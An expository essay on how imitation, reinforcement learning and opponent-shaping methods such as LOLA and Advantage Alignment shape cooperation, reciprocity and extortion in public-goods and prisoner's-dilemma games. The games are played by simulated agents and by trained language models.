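Cross learning and payoff-based imitation both lead to the replicator equation, but they are different processes. An imitator has to know what others earned, whereas a Cross learner or a Q-learner needs only its own rewards. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe imitation as "looking outward" and reinforcement learning as introspective.

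Learning from one's own rewards and copying successful others lead to the same place when another agent's payoff is a good estimate of what the imitator would earn by acting the same way. This is usually true in a large population whose members meet at random. It is often false in a small group or on a network, and the two rules can then lead to opposite outcomes.

### A public good that pays for itself

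Four players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns 6/4 = 1.5 to every player, including the one who gave it.

| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
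| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

A learner compares its own two actions. If two of the others contribute, it earns 3.5 by contributing and 3 by free-riding. Contributing earns 0.5 more whatever the others do, so four Cross learners with small steps end up contributing and earn 5 each.

An imitator inside the group compares its payoff with those of the other members. In every row with both types, a free-rider earns exactly 1 more than a contributor, because everyone receives the same share but only contributors give something up. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a single free-rider among three contributors takes over the group 64 per cent of the time, while a single contributor among three free-riders does so only 3 per cent of the time. If payoffs had no influence, both figures would be 25 per cent. Imitation therefore tends to lead the group to universal free-riding, where everyone earns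 nothing.

Free-riding in this game is a form of spite, since the free-rider gives up 0.5 of its own payoff to lower each other player's payoff by 1.5. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* models a related case, in which agents use their own rewards to choose partners but imitate higher earners when choosing between social and spiteful behaviour.

Whether learners and imitators disagree depends on group size and on whom the imitators observe. With a multiplier of r and n players, a learner gains r/n − 1 by contributing, while an imitator who compares players within its group always sees contributors earn 1 less than free-riders. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier of 6, a contributor gets back only 0.06 of each unit it gives, so learners free-ride too. If imitators instead belong to a large population that forms new groups of four at random, and they compare average payoffs across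 the whole population, they see contributors earn 0.5 more than free-riders, because each contributor shares in the return on its own contribution. These imitators would learn to contribute, as the learners do.

### Clusters and hubs

Comparing payoffs can also help cooperation. Network reciprocity is the claim that cooperation does better when agents interact only with a few neighbours, or when some agents have many more neighbours than others. The original example is Nowak and May's grid, on which cooperators survived among defectors.

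Suppose agents on a square grid each cooperate with all four neighbours or with none, and cooperating with a neighbour lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. A block of cooperators faces a block of defectors along a straight line. A defector on the line has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3. The cooperator opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9 − 4 = 5, and a cooperator further inside the block earns 8. If every agent copies its highest-earning neighbour, the defectors on the line become cooperators and the block of cooperators grows.

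A learner in either position would prefer to defect. The cooperator on the line would earn 9 instead of 5 by defecting, and the defector would earn −1 instead of 3 by cooperating. The imitators credit cooperation with a payoff that comes from having cooperative neighbours. A similar mistake destroyed cooperation in the public-good group, but on the grid it spreads cooperation.

Uneven networks can have a stronger effect. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* simulates imitators on networks of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average. Cooperation could dominate on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbours, but not on regular ones. The usual explanation is that hubs earn more in total because they play more games, so their neighbours copy them and they seldom copy anyone. A cooperative hub can therefore turn its neighbours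 into cooperators. This works only if agents compare total payoffs, since playing more games doesn't raise a hub's payoff per game.

### Tests with people

Researchers have tested network reciprocity on people, whom many of these imitation models were meant to describe. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses the largest experiment, in which 625 people played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 35 per cent on both networks. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts arranged groups of 24 people in five networks, from separate cliques to a random network, and found that the choice of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

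The exception is an experiment with more generous payoffs. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reports high and stable cooperation on fixed networks when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours, a threshold that evolutionary game theory had predicted. Cooperation declined when the ratio was lower or when the researchers reshuffled the players. The earlier experiments used lower ratios, so they refute the claim that uneven networks promote cooperation even when its benefits are modest, but not network reciprocity in general.

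People's individual decisions are harder to reconcile with imitation. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reports that subjects did not copy neighbours who earned more, even when shown everyone's payoffs. Zheng, Ou and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which imitation could account for about 62 per cent of strategy choices. But a later reanalysis of several experiments, including that one, found that people responded to their neighbours' actions and largely ignored their neighbours' payoffs.

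Many subjects followed a pattern called *moody conditional cooperation*. A player who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again when a larger share of neighbours cooperated. After defecting, the player is unlikely to cooperate, and the neighbours' choices hardly affect this. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled a population of such players together with steady cooperators and steady defectors. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a population with no network.

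### Which learning rule fits the human data?

This leaves open why people would behave this way. In *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) simulated 1,000 moody conditional cooperators who could change three numbers: their probability of cooperating after defecting, and the two that set how they respond to neighbours after cooperating. The researchers compared seven rules for changing these numbers.

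Under four of the rules, including the Fermi rule, players copy neighbours based on payoffs. With these rules, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network and was often zero. Under a best-response rule, players move towards whatever would have earned the highest payoff against their neighbours' last actions, and everyone ended up defecting on every network.

Only reinforcement learning fitted the data. Under this rule, a player becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned more than its aspiration level, and less likely to repeat behaviour that earned less. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With an aspiration level of 0.5, cooperation settled at about 30 per cent on every network, and the three numbers settled at values compatible with the experimental estimates.

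In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the same two researchers tested the rules on more networks, including one of emails within a university, using players with a single probability of cooperating. When players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff, there was no network effect. Network reciprocity in these simulations therefore came from comparing payoffs with neighbours, not from copying alone.

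The case against payoff comparison as an account of human play is fairly strong, because it rests on decisions in several experiments as well as on the final level of cooperation. The case for this particular learning rule is weaker:

- The result depends on the aspiration level. With an aspiration above the reward for mutual cooperation, about 50 per cent cooperated. With one below the payoff for mutual defection, cooperation depended on the network again. When players adjusted their aspirations as they went along, about 20 per cent cooperated.
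- Cimini and Sánchez matched average behaviour, and they note that the data on individuals were too noisy for a closer test.
- Copying the highest-earning neighbour remains possible if people make mistakes about 30 per cent of the time.
- Zheng, Ou and colleagues point out that other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same behaviour.

The simulations also show that different rules for learning from one's own rewards can lead to very different outcomes. Best response and aspiration learning both ignore what neighbours earn, but best response ends in full defection and aspiration learning ends in partial cooperation. Cross learning with small steps would also end in defection in this game, because a Cross learner has no aspiration level for its rewards to fall below.

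Learners who ignore others' payoffs can still cooperate more in a fixed network under some conditions. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) put 100 aspiration learners on a ring with two neighbours each. Cooperating cost 1 per neighbour, and each player's payoff was averaged over its neighbours. When the benefit was 6, players cooperated more if they kept the same neighbours than if their neighbours were reshuffled every round. When the benefit was 2, keeping the same neighbours made no difference.

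This is because cooperation is reinforced only when it earns more than the aspiration level, which was 1. With a benefit of 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour out of two earns 3 − 1 = 2, so pairs of neighbours can keep each other cooperating. With a benefit of 2, even a cooperator whose neighbours both cooperate earns only 2 − 1 = 1, so nothing reinforces cooperation. This pattern matches both the early experiments and those of Rand and colleagues. Because learning from one's own rewards can also produce network reciprocity, finding it in a population does not show that its members imitate each other.

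### Q-learners on a grid

Physicists have run many similar simulations with Q-learners. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each shared a public good with its four neighbours. In a group of five, contributing raises an agent's own payoff only if the multiplier is above 5. Cooperation appeared among Fermi imitators once the multiplier exceeded about 4.59, and among Q-learners once it exceeded about 3.29. When the Q-learners could also stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1, the threshold fell to about 2.02.

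The cooperators were also arranged differently. Just above the threshold, cooperating imitators formed clusters, as network reciprocity requires. Cooperating Q-learners were scattered evenly across the grid with no obvious clusters, so their cooperation must have a different cause.

Each Q-learner could see whether cooperators were a majority, half or a minority of its neighbours, and it gave future rewards a weight of 0.9 per round. Cooperation emerged mostly among agents whose neighbours were mainly defectors. At a multiplier of 3.29, an agent that contributes alone loses 0.34, but if one neighbour also contributes, it gains 0.32. According to the researchers, agents learn to avoid being surrounded by defectors, so they sometimes cooperate to keep better conditions possible.

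The lower threshold is therefore not due only to replacing imitation with learning, because these Q-learners also had information about their neighbours and gave weight to future rewards. An agent that maximised only its immediate reward would free-ride at any multiplier below 5, because contributing 1 would return less than 1. Consistent with this, cooperation failed in the simulations when agents put little weight on future rewards or quickly forgot past experience. Pairs of Q-learners can also sustain cooperation when they remember earlier rounds.

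Clusters can form among reinforcement learners under other conditions. In 2025, Wang, Shi and Zhou found spatial reciprocity only when agents interacted and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods, according to the review by Zheng, Ou and colleagues. If an agent plays with its neighbours but learns from agents elsewhere, its neighbours' cooperation has little influence on what it learns.

The level of cooperation in such models can be misleading. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Q-learners on a full grid kept cooperating in conditions where cooperators among Fermi imitators quickly die out. On a grid only a tenth full, many agents had no neighbours and received nothing whatever they did, so they chose at random, which an observer would record as 50 per cent cooperation. Uneven networks add another complication. *Evolution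 of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) points out that hubs see more neighbours than other agents do and need larger tables of estimates, so agents differ in what they know as well as in what they earn.

Populations that mix imitators with independent learners don't simply fall between the two pure cases. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, found that adding independent learners to a population of imitators reduced cooperation when the dilemma was mild and increased it when the dilemma was severe. A developer who adds learning agents to an existing population therefore needs to know the payoffs to predict even whether cooperation will rise or fall.

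### Two hundred thousand learners

Random meetings remove the effects of networks, which might bring learners and imitators back into agreement. Bouteiller and colleagues tested this by simulating 200,000 policy-gradient agents, and found different answers for the population average and for individual agents.

In the stag hunt, learning from one's own rewards and copying successful others led to the same outcome. With a stag worth 1.8, the tipping point is a 1/1.8, or 56 per cent, chance that another agent hunts stag. The agents' initial chances of hunting stag were spread around 50 per cent, and all of them learned to hunt hare, as the replicator equation predicts.

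In hawk-dove, the average policy settled at the mixture the replicator equation predicts, but few individuals played that mixture. Most became almost pure hawks or almost pure doves. They specialised slowly, and after 10,000 steps it was still unclear whether every agent would eventually do so. A single policy trained against itself on the same game learned to mix, so self-play would have reproduced the population's average behaviour but not the specialisation of its individuals.

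In rock-paper-scissors, the agents formed three groups of equal size, each playing one action almost all the time. According to Bouteiller and colleagues, chance meetings shift each agent's policy until it plays one action almost exclusively, and at that point a softmax policy hardly learns. After about 4,000 steps, random drift made the groups unequal. A few agents then managed to switch to the action that beat the largest group. This created a new largest group, and the population began to cycle.

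The researchers also simulated LOLA agents, a type of opponent shaper that allows for its partner's next learning step when it updates its own policy. The results changed in each game:

- In the stag hunt, a population of LOLA agents learned to hunt stag. With a stag worth 1.8, LOLA agents had to make up more than 86 per cent of a mixed population to bring the naive learners with them. With a stag worth 2, any share was enough.
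- In hawk-dove, individuals at first specialised faster, but the average took longer to settle. LOLA agents were no more likely than naive learners to become hawks.
- In rock-paper-scissors, every agent learned to play all three actions equally often, even when 70 per cent of the population were naive learners.

The accuracy of the averages in hawk-dove also depends on random pairing. Suppose that a fight costs each hawk 2. The replicator equation then predicts that one third of agents will be hawks and that agents will earn 0.67 on average. If each agent instead always met the same partner, with the payoffs and learning rule unchanged, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, as in the two-learner equations. Half the population would then be hawks, and the average payoff would be 1.

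### What an average hides

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, derived an equation that follows the whole spread of policies instead of only the average. For a game with two actions, let p(x, t) be the density of agents that play the first action with probability x at time t, and let v(x, t) be the speed at which learning changes x. Then

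∂p/∂t = −∂(p v)/∂x

In the equation, the number of agents in any small range of policies changes only when learning moves agents into or out of that range.

For Cross learners, v = x(1 − x) × gap, where the gap is the first action's payoff minus the second's. The average policy m therefore changes at the rate

dm/dt = gap × average of x(1 − x) = gap × [m(1 − m) − V]

where V is the variance of x across the population. Without V, this would be the replicator equation for the average. Differences between agents always slow the average down.

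Suppose every agent plays the first action half the time. The bracket is then 0.25. If instead half the agents play it 1 per cent of the time and the other half 99 per cent, the average is still one half, but the bracket is 0.0099, so the average moves about 25 times more slowly. For softmax policy gradient, whose speed contains the square of x(1 − x), it moves about 640 times more slowly. With two actions and random meetings, the average still moves towards the action with the higher payoff, so the spread affects only the speed.

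In the extreme case, each agent always plays one action, so V equals m(1 − m) and the bracket is zero. Cross learners then never change, however large the payoff gap, because they never try the other action. A population of imitators with the same behaviour follows the replicator equation at full speed, because each can see someone else using the better action. A researcher who measured only the average could not tell which population would respond to a change in payoffs.

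Hu and colleagues checked their equation against simulations of 1,000 agents that used Cross learning, Q-learning or direct gradient learning, and it predicted the average well in all three cases. In a public goods game where defecting always gave a payoff 0.5 higher, the Q-learners stopped at about 70 per cent defection. In another game, agents chose between two computer systems, each of which became more valuable as more agents used it. Cross and gradient learners ended up with whichever system started above its critical mass, while the starting point affected Q-learners less.

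The equation requires all agents to use the same learning rule with the same settings. Hu and colleagues warn against applying it to mixed or structured populations, which rules out grids and most real collections of AI agents. It also assumes that agents with the same policy receive the same reward, as they would if each played against the whole population. In the simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues, each agent instead met one random partner at a time. Once the population average in hawk-dove reaches equilibrium, the payoff gap is zero, so the equation predicts that every agent stops learning. In the simulations, agents kept learning because some happened to meet more hawks than others, and this luck probably turned them into specialists.

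## Do the results on reciprocity in repeated games hold for trained networks?

Agents that meet repeatedly can reciprocate, rewarding each other for cooperating and punishing each other for defecting. In evolutionary models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity lets cooperation spread and survive in large populations. Reciprocity can also sustain cooperation between trained networks, but networks seldom learn it through ordinary reinforcement learning. Networks that learn to cooperate may learn extortion first, although extortion is a losing strategy in most evolutionary models.

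### Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies never defect first, retaliate against defection, forgive opponents who cooperate again, and are easy to understand.

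A small group of tit-for-tat players can take over a population of defectors. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. The two types earn the same on average when tit-for-tat makes up (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17 of the population, so tit-for-tat spreads if it starts above about 6 per cent.

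Tit-for-tat performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens. Meanwhile, each earns an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. If two players use it and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) identifies this recovery as one of the strategy's two advantages. The other is that it exploits unconditional cooperators, because an accidental defection against them earns 5 and the strategy then keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common, which would let defectors invade. However,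 win-stay, lose-shift does badly against defectors, because it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5 per round while the defector averages 3.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

### An extortion strategy

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are memory-one strategies, which choose each move using only the outcome of the previous round. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some memory-one strategies can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this to claim an unfair share. The one in the table below keeps its gain over the mutual-defection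 payoff of 1 at three times its opponent's gain. The numbers are probabilities of cooperating in the next round.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. It earns 3.73 per round and its opponent earns 1.91. The opponent can refuse to cooperate, but then both earn 1.

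An opponent that only tries to raise its own payoff will give in to the extortioner. If it has always defected and then cooperates once, it loses 1 in that round. The extortioner responds by cooperating for an average of 7/13 of a round before it returns to defection, and a defector earns 4 more in a round when the extortioner cooperates. The opponent therefore gains 28/13 − 1, or about 1.15, overall. In simulations with a stricter extortioner, which took five times its opponent's gain, Press and Dyson let the opponent improve its strategy in small steps. The opponent always ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. They have no proof that this happens from every starting point.

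Press and Dyson's "evolutionary player" is a single agent that follows the gradient of its own payoff, so it is a naive learner. Their result that extortion succeeds against this player is therefore about learning within one agent. Extortion fails in a population where strategies spread by payoff.

### Why extortion fails in a large population

The extortioner in the table earns 2.36 per round against win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 1.45. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two extortioners earn only 1 each because neither cooperates after mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns more on average in any large mixture of the two, even though it earns less than the extortioner in every match between them.

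In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a related strategy that fixes its opponent's payoff at 2. It beat win-stay, lose-shift in individual matches, but went extinct under the replicator equation from every starting mixture they tried. Simulations of 1,024 agents gave similar results.

Extortion does better in very small populations, because an agent never plays itself and a lone extortioner meets only victims. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports simulations in which this advantage disappeared in populations of more than about ten. In larger populations, extortion could still help cooperation get started. Extortioners earn as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can accumulate there by chance. Win-stay,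 lose-shift does better against extortioners than against defectors, and can then take over.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that selection favours generous strategies, which punish defection only mildly. A generous player earns less than its opponent when cooperation is incomplete, but generous players cooperate fully with each other, and in a large population this matters more than outscoring opponents. Except when they were very small, populations spent more than 100 times as long near one group of generous strategies as they would have by chance. Stewart and Plotkin also found a strategy that could replace win-stay, lose-shift. Evolutionary models therefore support reciprocity much more strongly than they support any particular reciprocal strategy.

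### Why naive learners usually defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy had a separate probability of cooperating after each outcome, so it could represent tit-for-tat. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, the learners typically ended in mutual defection.

This game has cooperative equilibria. If both agents play tit-for-tat and care enough about the future, neither gains by defecting. But gradient training has to reach such an equilibrium from its starting point, where the gradient usually points away from it.

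If two agents each cooperate half the time, whatever happened in the previous round, both learn to defect more often, because defecting earns 1.5 more on average and doesn't change what the other agent does next. If one of them instead reacted to its partner's last move, cooperating would still earn the partner 1.5 less now, but each extra round of cooperation in return would add 3.5. The partner would therefore gain from cooperating only if the reacting agent was at least 43 percentage points (1.5/3.5) more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, and few random starting policies react this strongly.

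Once both agents usually defect, rounds that follow mutual cooperation are rare, so training hardly changes how the agents would behave in them. Softmax policy gradient is slow to learn about rare actions for the same reason.

In the evolutionary model, tit-for-tat players were able to take over a population of defectors when they made up 6 per cent of it. Those players began with the complete strategy and earned 3 points per round from each other. A single learner has to develop reciprocity in small steps while its partner is defecting, and gets no benefit until its partner responds. Evolutionary simulations can skip these steps if they draw new strategies at random or start with several strategies.

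### How LOLA changes the gradient

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, the opponent shaper from the previous section, which adds a term to the naive learner's update. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected rewards. If each agent has one parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, a naive learner changes θ₁ in proportion to ∂V₁/∂θ₁. A LOLA agent changes it in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

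where η is the size of the learning step it expects the other agent to take. The added term multiplies the benefit that agent 1 gets from a change in the other's parameter by agent 1's influence on the slope that the other follows.

A small example shows how this can produce reciprocity. Let cooperating cost an agent 1 and give the other agent 3. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 cooperates with probability q after a defection and q + r after cooperation, so r measures how reciprocal it is. Their average rewards over a long game are

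V₁ = 3y − (q + ry)
V₂ = 3(q + ry) − y

Agent 2's slope is 3r − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if r is above one third. Agent 1's slope with respect to r is −y because reciprocity makes it cooperate more often, which lowers its payoff. A naive learner would therefore reduce r. LOLA adds η × (3 − r) × 3 to Agent 1's slope. With y = 0.5, r = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the naive slope is −0.5 and the LOLA slope is about 1.24, so a LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal, and its partner starts learning to cooperate once r passes one third.

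In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a tournament between learning algorithms. Nobody programmed the agents to reciprocate or rewarded them for each other's success, so this is good evidence that a selfish learner can discover reciprocity if it takes the other agent's learning into account.

But LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects to influence the other without being influenced itself. LOLA also needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and computing the second derivatives it uses takes too much computation for a large language model.

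### Language models under ordinary training

Language models start from human text and later training, so they might already have enough cooperative habits to avoid mutual defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in sizes such as 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models played three games of ten rounds:

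- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name, so that a model couldn't simply recall the standard advice.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both know all the values. Each proposes how much to keep, and if the proposals add up to more than is available, the game divides the items in proportion to them.
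- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making proposals, and then see each other's hands and proposals.

In Trust-and-Split, two greedy agents each ask for all ten coins and get five, which are worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other. Each earns 27.5 per round on average. If they instead always give all the coins to the agent who values them more, each averages 50.

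The researchers trained the models with multi-agent GRPO, a policy gradient method. The agents play several games from the same random starting conditions, and the method reinforces moves that led to a higher return than in the other games. Each agent was a naive learner.

Every model ended near the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that payoff and became less cooperative. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

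Cooperative starting habits therefore did not prevent the outcome that naive learning produces in small networks. A known final round gives agents a reason to defect at the end, and possibly earlier, but this probably does not explain the result, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that avoids LOLA's second derivatives. It needs each agent's advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces agent 1's move in round t in proportion to its advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

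A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum covers earlier rounds k, γ discounts distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. If earlier rounds went well for agent 1, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help agent 2. If they went badly, it reinforces moves that hurt agent 2.

The values for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If the previous round went 2 better than expected for agent 1, and earlier rounds went as expected, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.43. Adding this to agent 1's advantage of −1 gives 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous round instead went 2 worse than expected, the total is −3.43 and training makes cooperation less likely.

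With this change, Qwen-2.5-7B learned to cooperate conditionally. The table gives average payoffs per round. The prisoner's dilemma result for two trained agents comes from three training runs, and the other results come from eight.

| Game | Two greedy agents | Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
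| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | about 50 |

The Advantage Alignment agents also defended themselves against greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 while the greedy agents earned 30.0. Unconditional cooperators, which were trained to maximise both players' total reward, earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents partly exploited these cooperators, much as win-stay, lose-shift does, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1.

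The added term was essential. Without it, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1. In half of the training games, the agents played against earlier versions of themselves. This variety mattered only in Split No-Comm, where the payoff fell from 111 to 83 without it. The payoff in Trust-and-Split did not fall.

The method is less reliable than it looks from the averages. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, ended with the model producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards. A company has this access when it trains its own agents against each other, but usually not when the other agent belongs to a competitor.

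### Learning to cooperate from varied opponents

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation without an opponent-shaping term. The agents were small recurrent networks that chose each move based on the history of the game. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

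Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not given their opponent's type. The study compared A2C, a standard policy gradient method, with a new method in which the network predicts how the game will continue and uses those predictions to choose moves. Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents, on average over ten runs.

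Either of two changes led to mutual defection. The first was to train agents only against another learning agent. The second kept the mixture of fixed and learning opponents, but told each agent its opponent's exact strategy if that strategy was fixed, or that the opponent was a learner. For the predictive method, the first change also removed fixed strategies from the data used to prepare the network, but the A2C agents, which had no such preparation, also defected.

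The researchers explain the result with a mechanism that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025, and they tested it one step at a time with the predictive method.

1. **Adapting within a game.** They trained an agent only against fixed random strategies. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy from the first rounds and switch to a good response. Researchers call such adaptation, without any change to the parameters, in-context learning.
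2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation the frozen agent's best response while defecting often enough to take a larger share. It earned about 0.9 per round.
3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each agent's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game. Training then reinforced this change, and the agents became cooperative.

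Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners end up defecting, but their strategies are fixed. Two extortioners that learn end up cooperating because each can raise its own payoff by giving in. When two copies of the extortioner in the table are stuck in mutual defection, each earns 1. If one starts cooperating after 10 per cent of mutual defections, its own payoff rises to about 1.23 and the other's to about 1.70. Each agent therefore has a reason to give in, even though the other gains more.

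This also explains why agents failed to cooperate when they were told who their opponents were. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out its opponent's strategy during play, so other learners have less opportunity to influence it. It can also learn one response for fixed opponents and another for learners, which restores the conditions that lead two naive learners to defect.

The step-by-step tests make this explanation more convincing than the final cooperation rate alone would. But the mechanism was less reliable with A2C. In the third step, A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues studied only one game with two actions, so it is unclear whether varied opponents would have the same effect on large language models in negotiations.

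### Variety and recognition

A variety of strategies helps cooperation in both evolutionary models and training, but for different reasons. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations that could choose only between constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift spent long periods defecting. Adding tit-for-tat or extortion helped them reach cooperation because agents could copy the new strategies. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, random strategies helped by giving the networks a reason to learn how to adapt, and no agent copied them.

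Recognising an opponent's type can lead to cooperation or defection. Adami and Hintze let a coercive strategy recognise and cooperate with its own kind. It could then resist constant defectors, and could displace them if it started above 20 per cent of the population. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, recognition led to defection. Adami and Hintze had built cooperation into their strategy, whereas the networks in the Weis experiment had to learn how to treat an opponent they recognised as another learner.

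Reciprocal strategies learned in training can also succeed in evolving populations. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a reciprocal strategy, found by reinforcement learning, that bases each move on the last two rounds. When the researchers introduced it into evolving populations with many other strategies, it became dominant and increased cooperation.

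### When extortion lasts

Extortion fails in a single large population because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other. This problem disappears when extortioners and their partners belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live in them, with each host playing only against its symbionts. When symbionts evolved faster, hosts learned to extort them and eventually took more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

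Separate AI agents resemble the two-population case, since an agent need not play against its own copies. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1 each per round. One was then replaced with a shaper, which updated its parameters once for every five updates of its opponent and saw a running count of earlier outcomes. The shaper learned to earn 3.96 per round, while the naive learner earned 0.1.

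This is worse for the victim than Press and Dyson's form of extortion, in which giving in yields a higher payoff than refusing. The naive learner could have received a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting, so its training had led it to a policy that was bad even for itself. Neither a best-response argument nor a payoff comparison within one population would predict this.

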